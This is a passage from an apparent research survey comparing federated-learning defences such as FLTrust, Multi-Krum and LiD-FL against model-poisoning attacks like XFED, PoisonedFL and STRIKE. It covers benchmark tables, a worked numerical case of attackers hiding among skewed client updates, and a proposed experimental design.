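Most results so far come from researchers who tested their own defence and chose the data, the attacks and the rival methods themselves. Researchers who propose an attack provide a useful check, because they want every defence to fail and so have little reason to favour one, although they may have a reason to make rival attacks look weak. Two such teams tested FLTrust alongside many other defences and reached opposite conclusions about it.

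### FLTrust comes out ahead

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan's *XFED* compares nine defences on six datasets. Its attack, also called XFED, exploits the tolerance that a defence must have for ordinary differences between honest clients. Each malicious client estimates this tolerance from changes in the shared model and pushes the model backwards without exceeding it. The malicious clients do not communicate with each other, and they know neither the server's defence nor anyone else's update.

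The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each defence lost under the most damaging attack against it, with 20% of clients malicious. The attacks were two versions of XFED and six older attacks. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records divided into 100 classes. SignGuard groups updates by their shares of positive and negative entries and keeps the largest group.

| Defence | Purchase | MNIST | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | HAR |
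|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 8.8 | 8.3 | 12.3 | 9.4 | 10.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 17.6 | 12.5 | 21.7 | 22.4 | 12.3 |
| Median | 37.1 | 14.3 | 71.0 | 38.2 | 12.2 |
| FoolsGold | 56.0 | 36.1 | 6.9 | 53.6 | 6.8 |
| SignGuard | 68.0 | 81.2 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 44.4 |
| FLAME | 52.9 | 79.2 | 66.1 | 67.5 | 56.2 |

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan conclude that XFED gets past every defence except FLTrust, which also held up when they raised the share of malicious clients to 30%. They recommend FLTrust wherever the server can collect a small root dataset. Otherwise they recommend Multi-Krum, if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. Multi-Krum is a doubtful substitute when few clients take part in each round. In a test on Purchase with 10,000 clients, where 100 took part in each round and 20% were malicious, Multi-Krum lost up to 45.2 points, compared with 6.7 for FLTrust.

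FLTrust's lead also depends on its root dataset, which had 100 examples. The next table shows FLTrust's accuracy on Purchase as more of those examples came from a single class.

| Share from one class | No attack | Under XFED |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.9 | 65.1 |
| 0.3 | 71.5 | 61.6 |
| 0.5 | 68.5 | 58.3 |
| 0.7 | 61.9 | 47.1 |
| 0.9 | 60.2 | 43.1 |

Multi-Krum, which needs no root dataset, kept 57.1% under the same attack. FLTrust therefore loses its advantage somewhere between a bias of 0.5 and 0.7. (With 100 classes, even a bias of 0.1 is uneven, because one class supplies ten examples and the other 99 classes share the remaining 90.)

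The main tests provide little evidence about skew, because clients had similar data in every dataset except HAR, where each client is a real person. On HAR, FoolsGold's worst loss was smaller than FLTrust's. This fits FoolsGold's assumption that honest clients differ from one another, but FoolsGold also beat FLTrust on EMNIST, where clients had similar data. FoolsGold lost more than 50 points on Purchase and CIFAR-10, so a server could not rely on it without knowing in advance whether it would do well or badly.

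Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan also varied the group probability on MNIST and Purchase from 0.1 to 0.9. A value of 0.1 means no skew on MNIST, which has ten classes, but some skew on Purchase, which has 100 classes and would need 0.01 for an even spread. On MNIST, the damage XFED did to five of the defences, including FoolsGold and FLAME, stayed about the same at every level of skew. On Purchase, the damage shrank as skew grew, but only because the models were already less accurate without an attack, so the smaller loss does not show that the defences worked better.

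A larger benchmark gives FLTrust some support. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 defences under 15 attacks without proposing a defence of its own. On skewed data, only FLTrust kept an average accuracy of about 80% against the eight attacks that manipulate updates directly. However, such an average can hide a complete failure, since a defence with 90% accuracy under seven of these attacks and 10% under the eighth would also average 80%.

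### PoisonedFL breaks FLTrust

Those 15 attacks do not include PoisonedFL, which Xie, Fang and Gong introduced in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. Most defences judge each round separately and weaken an attack without stopping it completely. Older attacks change direction from round to round, so their remaining effects largely cancel out. PoisonedFL picks one random direction and pushes the model that way throughout training, so even weak pushes add up. It uses fake clients that have no real data and receive only the shared model.

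Xie, Fang and Gong simulated 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, which made up about 17% of the total. A random tenth of the clients took part in each round. The group probability was 0.5 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.2 for CIFAR-10, while the Purchase data were spread evenly. The table shows accuracy without an attack, then under PoisonedFL. FLCert trains several models on different subsets of clients and combines their predictions by vote.

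| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Purchase | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 96.6 → 11.4 | 83.3 → 11.6 | 78.6 → 32.7 | 65.2 → 11.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 97.9 → 24.7 | 84.4 → 21.9 | 88.9 → 26.4 | 65.3 → 10.0 |
| Median | 95.3 → 13.5 | 79.4 → 12.3 | 83.3 → 29.5 | 65.5 → 10.0 |
| FLAME | 97.1 → 11.4 | 84.1 → 28.1 | 87.8 → 71.9 | 62.5 → 19.9 |
| FLCert | 96.7 → 11.9 | 82.5 → 28.1 | 81.7 → 56.4 | 62.1 → 10.0 |

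FLTrust fails as badly as the rules that follow the majority. In the table, only FLAME and FLCert keep more than half of their accuracy, and only on Purchase. FLCert's collapse on the other three datasets shows that keeping several models does not help much if attackers can corrupt most of them, because the corrupted models then outvote the rest.

The PoisonedFL attack does not need skewed data. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the models to roughly random guessing at every level of skew tested, from a group probability of 0.1 to 1. The older attacks depended on skew and were less effective when honest clients sent similar updates.

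The researchers also designed two detectors for their own attack. One looked for clients that keep pushing in the same direction, and the other for clients that send nearly identical updates. Both caught the original attack, but a modified version evaded them and still ruined the model.

### Why do the two results differ?

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan included PoisonedFL among the older attacks in their comparison and found that it had little effect on FLTrust. The loss on MNIST was 7.2 percentage points, compared with 85.2 in the original PoisonedFL paper. On CIFAR-10 it was 6.1 compared with 54.0, and on Purchase it was 3.2 compared with 45.8.

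Neither skew, the share of attackers nor the participation rate explains the difference. The clients in *XFED*'s main tests had similar data, but PoisonedFL's designers found the attack equally effective on such data. The share of attackers was no lower in *XFED*. PoisonedFL's designers also report that its effect hardly changed as participation varied from 1% to 100% of clients per round, and FLTrust lost little in *XFED*'s tests with 1% participation.

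The length of training is a more likely explanation. On MNIST, *XFED* trained for 275 rounds, whereas the original experiments ran for more than 2,000, so an attack that works by accumulation had much less time to succeed. Short training also makes some rival attacks look stronger. In the original MNIST test with the trimmed mean, an older attack by Fang and colleagues caused large errors for roughly the first 1,000 rounds, after which the model recovered. Stopping that test after 275 rounds would have measured the older attack near its strongest, before PoisonedFL had much time to build up.

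Training length may not be the only factor. In *XFED*'s test on Purchase with 10,000 clients, Multi-Krum lost 41.4 points to PoisonedFL and FLTrust lost only 3.6, although both trained for 500 rounds. FLTrust's weighting of updates could explain this gap. The fake clients' updates follow a random direction, which is almost at right angles to the server's update, so FLTrust gives them little or no weight. Multi-Krum gives full weight to every update it accepts. The attack would therefore need more rounds to build up under FLTrust. Running *XFED*'s configuration for several thousand rounds would test this explanation.

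The root datasets may also have differed. On Purchase without an attack, FLTrust was 12.8 points less accurate than plain averaging in the PoisonedFL experiments, but less than one point less accurate in *XFED*. The reference was probably worse in the PoisonedFL experiments. But on MNIST, FLTrust was only 1.3 points behind plain averaging and still collapsed under PoisonedFL, so a poor root dataset cannot be the whole explanation.

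Both teams have an interest in their own attack looking strong. But Fang and Gong also helped develop FLTrust, so they knew how to run it and had no obvious reason to make it look bad. FLTrust's good results in *XFED* cover only a few hundred rounds, so someone would need to repeat the test over a long training run to show whether it holds up in a system that keeps training for months.

### Switching between rules

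If no single aggregation rule copes with every attack, the server could choose among several in each round. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and HAR in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*. Their server runs six rules, including Krum, the median, centred clipping and DnC, on the same updates, then keeps the resulting model that performs best on 100 trusted examples.

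In the experiments, all 30 clients took part in every round, and up to 40% of them were malicious. The HAR data was naturally skewed, and the researchers used a Dirichlet distribution to skew the other two datasets. The hybrid had the best average accuracy across attacks, even though the researchers tuned each rival and reported its best result. It wasn't the best against every attack. For example, Krum did better on Fashion-MNIST when 40% of clients sent the reversed honest average (inner product manipulation).

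Newer rules did not reliably outperform older ones. Centred clipping, DnC and SignGuard lost so much accuracy under inner product manipulation that they could fall behind the median and the trimmed mean.

The trusted examples matter, since switching rules at random led to large losses under some attacks. Ten examples sometimes gave worse results than random switching, while 1,000 were only slightly better than 100. The main drawback is the extra computation. Combining the updates took 1.2 seconds per round on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.3 for Krum, although the server could run the six rules in parallel.

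Yue and colleagues left out FLTrust and similar defences, arguing that skew makes honest updates differ from the server's reference, which makes the reference unreliable. The effect of a biased root dataset supports this objection, but they did not test it. Their own method also relies on trusted data, although it uses them to judge six finished models instead of each client. This does little for an honest client with rare data if its update has little influence under all six rules. Even if one rule gives the update more weight, the 100 trusted examples may include only one or two from that client's classes, which is hardly enough to affect which model is chosen.

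The researchers then attacked their own defence. The six rules mostly guard against updates that are very large or point the wrong way. The new attack, TrapSetter, needs neither kind of update because it searches for a nearby model that performs badly. With 30% of clients malicious, it lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points more than the other attacks did. A version without access to honest clients' updates also did more damage than most of the other attacks.

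### Varying skew and attackers together

Yue and colleagues also measured how skew and attackers interact. During local training, each client records the length of its model's parameter vector after every step. The client heterogeneity H is the average, over all steps t and all pairs of clients m and n, of

(‖wₘᵗ‖ − ‖wₙᵗ‖)².

Honest clients are expected to drift further apart when they start from a poisoned model, so a higher H suggests a more powerful attacker. H rose with the share of malicious clients and with the strength of inner product manipulation. It was also higher on skewed data than on data that was similar across clients.

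More skew did not always raise H further. On Fashion-MNIST, H peaked at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3 and was lower at 0.1, where the data are more skewed. On CIFAR-10, it peaked at 0.3 with 10% of clients malicious but at 0.1 with 40%. The effect of skew therefore depends on the share of malicious clients, and tests that vary only one of the two can fail to show this.

H is a rough measure. The parameter vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same length, so H does not distinguish between them, although the two models may behave quite differently. The researchers also calculated H from honest clients only. A real server could not identify those clients, and malicious clients could invent their records.

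Several newer papers test on skewed data and with more than one share of attackers, but each mainly tests its own method. In *FedIDM* (2026), a defence that uses artificial data to judge updates became less accurate as the data became more skewed (the Dirichlet parameter fell from 0.5 to 0.1), and a separate test varied the share of attackers. *ProDiGy* (2025) compares similar and skewed data with three of ten clients malicious, and varies the share of attackers separately. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) tests attacker shares between 20% and 40% on skewed data and includes an attack designed to exploit skew. In one of its tests, two rival defences failed to converge even without an attack.

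The FedGreed test on MNIST, in which some clients sent noise, is still the clearest example of how skew and the number of attackers together affect accuracy. Strong skew lowered accuracy by less than three points when three of the ten clients were attackers, but ruined the model when eight were. A test with only three attackers would therefore have greatly understated the effect of skew.

### The families side by side

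The next table compares the main families of defence. The attacker share is the highest that researchers tested, and the skew setting is from the same test unless noted otherwise. α is the Dirichlet parameter and q is the group probability.

| Family | What it trusts | Highest attacker share | Skew | Adaptive attack tested? | Cost to honest clients with rare data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority or densest group (Krum, median, DnC) | Other clients' updates | 40% (DnC) | α = 0.5 | Yes, against Krum and the median | Without attackers, the median fell to 80.4% on MNIST, against 98.8% for averaging |
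| Comparison with a server update (FLTrust) | Root dataset | 90% in one passage, "over 40%" in another | q = 0.5 | Yes | No weight for updates that point away from the server's |
| Tests of what an update does (FedGreed, FedGuard) | Root dataset or shared examples | 90% (FedGuard) | α = 0.01, as stated | No | FedGreed can drop them; FedGuard is designed to avoid this |
| Anomaly detection (FoolsGold, EnCAgg) | An assumption about attackers, or a few known honest clients | 99% (FoolsGold) | One digit per honest client | Yes, against EnCAgg, with up to 60% | FoolsGold can drop clients that resemble each other |
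| Several models (LiD-FL, MUDGUARD) | A minimum share of honest clients, or the grouping | 80% (LiD-FL); 60% (MUDGUARD) | None (LiD-FL); q up to 0.9 (MUDGUARD) | Yes, against MUDGUARD | They may get no model that suits them |
| Switching between rules (Yue and colleagues) | 100 trusted examples | 40% | Dirichlet or natural | Yes | Not measured |

The share of malicious clients in each test is not a sound basis for ranking the families of defences, because researchers chose how high to go and the attacks differed greatly in difficulty. FoolsGold's 99% comes from a test against sybils that flipped labels and sent similar updates, which FoolsGold is designed to detect. In *XFED*, where malicious clients worked independently, FoolsGold lost 56 points on Purchase with only 20% of clients malicious.

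The skew settings are not comparable either. α and q describe different populations of clients, and FedGuard's results suggest that its data were less skewed than the stated 0.01. A "yes" for adaptive attacks can also cover attacks of very different strength. The original adaptive attack on FLTrust did no more damage than one not designed for FLTrust, whereas TrapSetter clearly outperformed earlier attacks.

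The harm to clients with rare data is the least certain entry, because most studies report only accuracy on a shared test set. On a balanced test set with 100 classes, a model that misclassifies every example of one class loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. FLTrust's loss of less than one point on Purchase without an attack could be harmless noise or the near-total loss of one class. Accuracy for each client or class would distinguish the two.

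Comparisons are fairest within a single study. In *XFED*, FLTrust was the most consistent defence over a few hundred rounds with mostly similar data. In the PoisonedFL experiments, no defence was reliable. Neither study included a defence that tests what updates do, such as FedGreed, or one that returns a list of models, such as LiD-FL, so there is no independent ranking of all the families on the same skewed data.

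### How many malicious clients are realistic?

Resistance to a malicious majority is valuable only if an attacker can assemble one. According to *XFED*, *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2022) considered coordinated attacks impractical because they are costly and risk detection, and concluded that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. To control 20% of the clients in a system of a million phones, an attacker would need 200,000 devices. The attacker would also need a way to reach these devices, which join and leave unpredictably, and firewalls might notice the traffic.

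Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan agree that coordination is impractical but reject the conclusion about averaging. They argue that malware could infect phones through a malicious app or a compromised software update, and each phone could then act alone. They cite Triada, Joker and Stuxnet as malware that spread quietly or selected its targets. On MNIST, their attack, XFED, broke five defences when only 5% of clients were malicious.

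This removes the need for coordination, but the attack still needs many infected devices, since even 5% of a million phones is 50,000. The main experiments also do not match the scenario. They mostly simulate 30 to 200 clients that all take part in every round, which is typical of a network of hospitals or companies, and the paper calls breaching many such organisations extremely difficult. The tests with 10,000 and 50,000 clients are closer to a phone network.

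Fake clients are easier to create than infected ones because, as Xie, Fang and Gong point out, an attacker can imitate many Android phones on one laptop. With 60 fake clients and 1,200 honest ones (a ratio of 5%), PoisonedFL broke every defence tested on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME. To form a majority in a network of a million honest phones, an attacker would need over a million fake clients. That is conceivable if joining is free and automatic, but much harder if the server checks each device.

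Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan make this objection to fake clients, and Xie, Fang and Gong concede that their attack is harder among banks or hospitals, which usually verify one another before training a model together. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) proposes a technical check in which client devices provide evidence about the software they run. In the paper's own tests, the method reduced the success rate of targeted attacks to zero. Such a check could stop both fake phones and malware that alters updates, but it cannot by itself confirm that the training data are labelled correctly.

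Attackers can also gain a majority in a single round without having one overall. If 30% of all clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random for each round, at least six of the ten will be malicious in about one round in 21. At 20%, this happens in about one round in 160. With 100 clients per round, a malicious majority practically never occurs, so a server can largely avoid this by drawing more clients.

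Sampling more clients does not help those with rare data. Suppose 10,000 of a million phone users write in a minority language. An attacker with 20,000 fake clients controls only 2% of the network but outnumbers the honest users of that language two to one. The same ratio appears in Fung and colleagues' opening experiment, where two attackers outnumbered the only honest client that held images of the digit 1.

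## Would an attack that hides among skewed honest updates defeat these defences?

STRIKE hides harmful updates in a dense, off-centre group of honest ones. Liu and colleagues tested it only against rules that trust dense groups, and they left possible defences to future work. A search for papers from 2025 and 2026 that cite STRIKE or use a similar attack found none that tested such an attack against a defence that does not follow the majority, though such a test may exist, perhaps in an appendix.

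### The closest tests so far

Good results against older attacks do not reliably predict how a defence will fare against STRIKE. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, DnC was among the next best defences after FLTrust on skewed data, with an average accuracy of about 66%, yet STRIKE defeated it on FEMNIST. We therefore cannot tell from FLTrust's higher average whether STRIKE would defeat it too.

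There is some evidence on how a defence that does not need an honest majority fares against ordinary attacks when data is skewed. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a version of Bant, which weights updates by how much they lower the server's loss, that first compresses the updates to half their size by random projection. The table shows this version's best accuracy without an attack, then how many percentage points each attack lowered it.

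| | Similar data | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 91.0 | 89.6 | 87.2 | 84.2 |
| Lost to label flipping, 60% attackers | 4.8 | 3.9 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Lost to sign flipping, 60% attackers | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| Lost to inner product manipulation, 70% attackers | 8.3 | 7.0 | 17.3 | 17.3 |

The method, which the paper calls highly robust to skew, kept learning with a malicious majority. But each of the three attacks did at least twice as much damage under the strongest skew as when clients held similar data, although none was designed to exploit skew.

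ALIE is closer to STRIKE because it hides within the spread of honest updates. In *Bant*, a variant of the method exceeded 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ALIE with 40% attackers. But the skew was mild (α = 1), and ALIE starts from the average of the honest updates, while STRIKE starts from the crowded group of honest updates beside that average.

*Federated Art Chase* shows that a harmful update can easily pass FLTrust without hiding. All ten clients received a positive trust score in every round of every run. Honest clients' scores averaged 0.38 to 0.43 and malicious clients' 0.16 to 0.29, so FLTrust reduced the malicious clients' influence but never excluded them. When half of the clients planted a backdoor, its success rate was only 4.0% after 50 rounds, up from 3.0% ten rounds earlier.

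*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that also exploits differences between clients' data. Several clients carry it out together. It plants a backdoor, whereas STRIKE lowers accuracy in general.

In the absence of a direct test, the effect of STRIKE on the other defences has to be inferred from how they work.

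### Comparing directions: a worked case

Suppose that of eight honest clients, five send (1, 0) and three send (0, 1), so the honest average is (0.625, 0.375). Two attackers send (0.96, −0.28), which is close to the larger group but on the side away from the average. All ten updates have length 1. The attack follows STRIKE's idea, though not its exact formula.

A rule that averages the eight most densely packed updates keeps the five common ones, both attackers and only one of the three rare ones. The table compares its result with FLTrust's for four unit-length server updates. The "no attack" columns leave out the attackers, but the density rule is still set for two, so it keeps only six of the eight honest updates.

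| Rule | Result, no attack | Result, attack | Error, no attack | Error, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.692, 0.244) | 0 | 0.15 |
| Densest group | (0.833, 0.167) | (0.865, 0.055) | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| FLTrust, server update along (1, 1) | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.674, 0.280) | 0 | 0.11 |
| FLTrust, along the honest average | (0.735, 0.265) | (0.778, 0.162) | 0.16 | 0.26 |
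| FLTrust, along (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.989, −0.078) | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| FLTrust, along (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With a balanced reference, FLTrust's error is about a quarter of the density rule's. With a reference that leans entirely towards the crowd, its error is larger than the density rule's, and the second coordinate turns negative. Most of that error is present even without an attack, because FLTrust gives the three rare clients no weight.

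The error has two parts. Let h be FLTrust's result from the honest clients alone, a the attackers' rescaled update and W their share of the total trust score. Then the attack moves the result by exactly

W · (a − h).

With the balanced reference, W is 0.145 and the distance from h to a is 0.74, so their product is 0.11. The remaining error, the distance from h to the honest average, comes from the reference. STRIKE can increase W only by imitating clients that score well, and rescaling prevents it from increasing the length of a. FLTrust therefore limits the damage from a small group of hidden attackers, as long as honest clients also score well.

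The reference that points along the honest average is not the best one, because FLTrust then counts the larger group twice, once for having more clients and again for each client's higher score. If the server's update in this example mixes the two groups' directions in proportion to its root examples, FLTrust beats the density rule as long as more than about 24% of those examples come from the rare group, which makes up 37.5% of honest clients. The root examples therefore don't have to match the honest clients' proportions exactly, though the threshold would be different for other groups and attacks.

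Attackers who knew that the server used a balanced reference would join the rare group rather than the crowd. If both do so and send (0, 1), the result is (0.5, 0.5) and the error rises from 0.11 to 0.18. A test that ran STRIKE unchanged against FLTrust could therefore make FLTrust look safer than it is.

*KeTS* (2025) also warns that FLTrust often mistakes honest clients for outliers on very skewed data. Another filter depends on a proxy dataset, and Nguyen and colleagues advise using it only when the proxy resembles the data the model will be used on. They also say that stronger skew may require a trusted signal of this kind. But stronger skew also makes a good reference dataset harder to obtain.

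### Can the server repair a skewed reference?

*GuardFed* (2025) corrects imbalance by reweighting. Its server trains a reference model on artificial data, weighting each example according to how common its combination of group and label is. It then scores updates by their cosine similarity to the reference and by their effect on fairness between groups. In the worked case, such weights could turn a reference of (1, 0.1) towards (1, 1), but they could not change a reference of (1, 0) if its data contain no rare examples to reweight. The server also has to know which groups to balance.

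*PVBRF-ID* (2026), a system for detecting intrusions in oilfield networks, compares taking the reference from a root dataset with taking it from the previous round's combined update. The server already has the previous update, but using it can carry over bias from the clients' updates. Suppose FLTrust starts with the balanced reference, then uses its own last result as the next reference while every client keeps sending the same update. With the two attackers present, the second coordinate falls from 0.280 to 0.098 and then to −0.023 in the third round. Even without them, it falls from 0.375 to 0.178.

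With the root dataset, PVBRF-ID uses a cosine threshold of 0 or −0.3. A threshold of −0.3 accepts an honest client whose update points moderately away from the reference. In the worked case with a reference of (1, 0), it would accept every update. If the server then averaged the accepted updates equally, the hidden attack would cause an error of 0.15, far below FLTrust's 0.58. The lenient threshold also helps attackers. Two attackers who sent updates of length 1 right at the threshold could cause an error of 0.32, still below the density rule's 0.40.

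Separate references for different groups, as in FoggyTrust, would preserve the rare clients' direction. If the references are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the server weights the two results by group size, the combined result is (0.692, 0.246), with an error of 0.15. But the attackers still increase the weight of whichever group they join. Rassou and Gonzalez also warn that trust scores leave less room for error with ten clients in a group than with 100 in one pool. Their method gained little against label flipping. They attribute this to wrong labels producing updates that look plausible and agree with one another.

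### Passing a test of the loss

An update passes a loss test if it improves the model on the server's data enough to rank above some honest updates. In the worked case, let a share p of the root dataset be common data. Starting from a model at (0, 0), the server's loss is

L = p(1 − w₁)² + (1 − p)(1 − w₂)².

With balanced data, each honest update reduces the loss from 1 to 0.5, while the attackers' update reduces it only to 0.82. If p is 0.625, as it is among the honest clients, a rare honest update reduces the loss to 0.625 and a malicious one reduces it to 0.615. Zeno, which drops the lowest-ranked updates, would then drop those of two rare honest clients and return the same result as the density rule.

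LFR does better. It measures how the combined model changes when the server leaves out one client. The next table shows the error under attack when each defence is configured for two attackers. FLTrust's reference follows the same mixture of data.

| Common data in the root dataset | FLTrust | Zeno | LFR with plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 62.5% | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

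LFR removes both attackers until common data make up about 78% of the root dataset. Above that, it removes two rare clients instead. Because LFR tests updates in combination, it also helps against attackers who copy the common update exactly. Zeno cannot distinguish these attackers from honest clients even with balanced data, and if it happens to drop two rare clients, the error is 0.35. LFR drops two of the seven identical common updates, which restores the honest average whether or not the dropped updates came from the attackers.

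With 62.5% common data, FedGreed would stop at (1, 0), the best single update. Neither the attackers nor the rare clients would have any influence, and the error would be 0.53. Kritharakis and colleagues tried two attacks on FedGreed, but neither targets this gap between the best single client and the honest average.

No loss test restricts how an update affects the model on data the server lacks. If the model had a third parameter for a class missing from the root dataset, an attacker could send an ordinary common update that also damages that parameter. Zeno would penalise the extra length slightly, and FedGreed would not penalise it at all. Balancing the classes in the root dataset therefore doesn't protect a class missing from it, or protect against a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't contain.

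### Passing an anomaly test

STRIKE is best suited to attacking detectors that learn what is normal from the bulk of the updates. Sameera and colleagues say that GShield needs no assumptions about the clients' data distributions, but it learns what is normal from the larger, denser cluster. In the worked case, the average cosine similarity with the other participants is 0.66 for a common honest client, 0.55 for an attacker and 0.16 for a rare honest client. A detector that accepts scores near the top keeps the attackers and rejects the rare clients, which gives an error of 0.58.

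SpectralKrum has a similar weakness. Tripathi and colleagues note that distance-based rules may switch between honest subgroups or select a well-placed attack instead of the honest consensus. SpectralKrum's subspace test adds little protection if the malicious updates lie mainly in directions where the model has already moved, as is likely when an attack starts from the average of a large honest group.

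FoolsGold would penalise STRIKE's attackers because they all send the same update. But attackers whose updates varied as much as those of the honest clients they hide among would look no more suspicious than those clients. *ProDiGy* rewards closeness to other clients but penalises suspicious similarity. With three malicious clients out of ten on skewed CIFAR-10, it performed better than the defences it was compared with, including under ALIE and inner product manipulation. It might catch STRIKE's identical updates, but an attack that matched the natural variation among honest updates would be harder to catch.

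RECESS, which checks whether each client responds steadily to altered models, may resist this kind of attack better than the other defences, but Liu and colleagues did not test it. They class it with defences that trust dense groups, although it judges clients against their own earlier behaviour. STRIKE has to compute its malicious update from honest updates for the same model. In a RECESS test round every client receives a different model, so attackers have no comparable updates to imitate. To evade RECESS, they would have to recognise the test, answer it honestly and resume the attack in normal rounds.

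An attacker who must stay close to normal behaviour can usually do less harm, but few defences come with a limit on the harm that remains possible. *AntiFLipper* (2025), a defence against label flipping, acknowledges this for attackers who stay near its trust threshold by flipping only some labels or by coordinating, but it gives no numerical bound on the harm they could do.

Detecting malicious updates by their direction may also get harder as training goes on. *Secure-CHG* (2026) argues that near the end of training the average honest update approaches random noise, so cosine similarity to it no longer separates honest from malicious clients. With skewed data, individual updates may remain large but cancel out in the average. An attacker could then imitate any of several groups of honest clients, and the average would give only a very weak direction for comparison. FLTrust has some protection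 because it rescales every update to the length of the server's own. If the server's update also becomes short, each round can do less harm, though small changes can accumulate over many rounds, as PoisonedFL showed.

### Surviving on a list of models

LiD-FL applies one client's update at a time, so an attacker has to win votes for its update and cannot simply shift an average towards the majority. With eight honest clients out of ten, the server needs only one model. If that model is (0, 0) and the attackers' candidate is (0.96, −0.28), the five clients with common data vote for the candidate because it improves their own results. With the attackers' votes, it wins by seven to three, although it worsens results on rare data.

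A longer list changes the outcome. Suppose the server keeps two models and the candidates are (1, 0), (0, 1) and the attackers' model. The five common clients vote for the first and the three rare clients for the second. The attackers' model gets at most two votes, so the server drops it. If there were only one rare client, however, the two attackers could vote for their own model and the server would drop the rare client's model instead. Hidden attackers therefore do little harm here as long as each kind of honest client has its own model and outnumbers them.

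MUDGUARD, which trains a model for each group, would probably place the hidden attackers with the common clients. That group's average would be (0.989, −0.080), so the attack would hardly affect its model's performance on common data. If the rare clients had their own group, the attack would not affect their model. But it would make the common group's model slightly worse on rare data, which members of that group might encounter later.

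### Making honest updates more alike

The worked case shows why Liu and colleagues expect reducing skew to weaken STRIKE. If every honest update moves halfway towards the honest average and the attackers keep the same relative distance from the crowd, the density rule's error falls from 0.40 to 0.20. With a reference of (1, 0), the angle between FLTrust's result and the honest average falls from about 35° to 13°.

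Mixing updates on the server is not enough. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing Byzantine defences, includes nearest-neighbour mixing for skewed data, but STRIKE defeated it. Other methods change how honest clients train:

| Method | How it brings updates closer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| FedProx | Adds a penalty for moving away from the shared model | Slower learning if the penalty is strong |
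| SCAFFOLD | Corrects each client's steps using records of its own and the average direction | About twice the traffic, and records that clients must keep between rounds |
| Weighted losses | Changes how much each example counts in local training | Noisier updates where a client has few examples of a class |
| Shared training data | Adds the same examples to every client's data | Suitable data that everyone may see |

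If FedProx halves every honest update in the worked case, the updates move closer together but keep their directions. FLTrust rescales them anyway, so the attack works exactly as before. SCAFFOLD does change the directions, but its correction relies on an average direction that depends on what clients send, so attackers might corrupt it. SCAFFOLD also suits hospitals better than phones that take part once every few months.

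Weighted losses, used in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025), cannot supply examples of a class that a client lacks. Shared data can, but the wrong mixture pulls every honest client towards it. The server then faces the same difficulty as with a root dataset. Even removing skew entirely might not stop STRIKE, which remained competitive on unskewed data.

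### The missing experiment

A useful test would vary the clients' data and the server's reference data separately. Most experiments with FLTrust vary only one of them, and the problem doesn't show up when the reference data is drawn from the clients' pooled data. The reference data should be biased towards the crowd in some runs and away from it in others, because the same amount of bias had very different effects in the worked example.

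| What to vary | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Differences between clients | None, α = 0.5, α = 0.1, and a natural split such as FEMNIST |
| Reference data | Balanced, same mixture as the clients, leaning towards the crowd, leaning towards rare classes |
| Share of attackers | 0%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% |
| Attack | STRIKE unchanged, a version adapted to each defence, Mimic, tuned ALIE and inner product manipulation |
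| Attacker's knowledge | All honest updates, or only data held by the attackers |

*Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) assumes by default that the attacker knows the aggregation rule and sees every client's update. This is a sensible worst case, but it gives STRIKE information that real clients lack, so researchers should also test attackers without it. They should tune the older attacks to the skewed data, as in *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*, choose each attack's strength on separate validation data, and run some tests for thousands of rounds.

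The defences also need fair settings. PVBRF-ID's tests configure the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum for up to three attackers in every run, including runs without any, which shows how much the precaution harms performance. The comparison should also include DnC and plain averaging, to check that STRIKE works on the chosen data.

Some of the damage in such experiments comes from losing honest data. If a hospital turns malicious, the model loses that hospital's contribution even if the server blocks the attack perfectly. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), which studies collaborations between a few hospitals, uses leave-out controls to separate this loss from the harm caused by the attack. The same control here would compare a run that includes the attackers with a matching run that leaves those clients out. The difference between the two runs would be the harm from the attack itself.

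Average accuracy would not be enough to judge the result. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) found that its defence kept fewer honest clients when α fell from 0.5 to 0.1. It acknowledges that its overall acceptance rates do not show whether most rejections were of clients with very skewed or small datasets. The missing experiment should therefore report accuracy for each class and client, and the weight each honest client received. In a simulation, researchers can also measure the distance between the server's result and the true honest average in every round, which would show whether the hidden updates or a poor reference caused the error.

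Testing every combination of four levels of client skew, four references and five attacker shares would take 80 runs for each defence and attack, or 400 with five repeats. A much smaller first study could run FLTrust, LFR and DnC on FEMNIST with 20% attackers and the four references. That would be enough to test the main prediction of the worked case, that a balanced reference contains the attack and one that leans towards the crowd makes matters worse.
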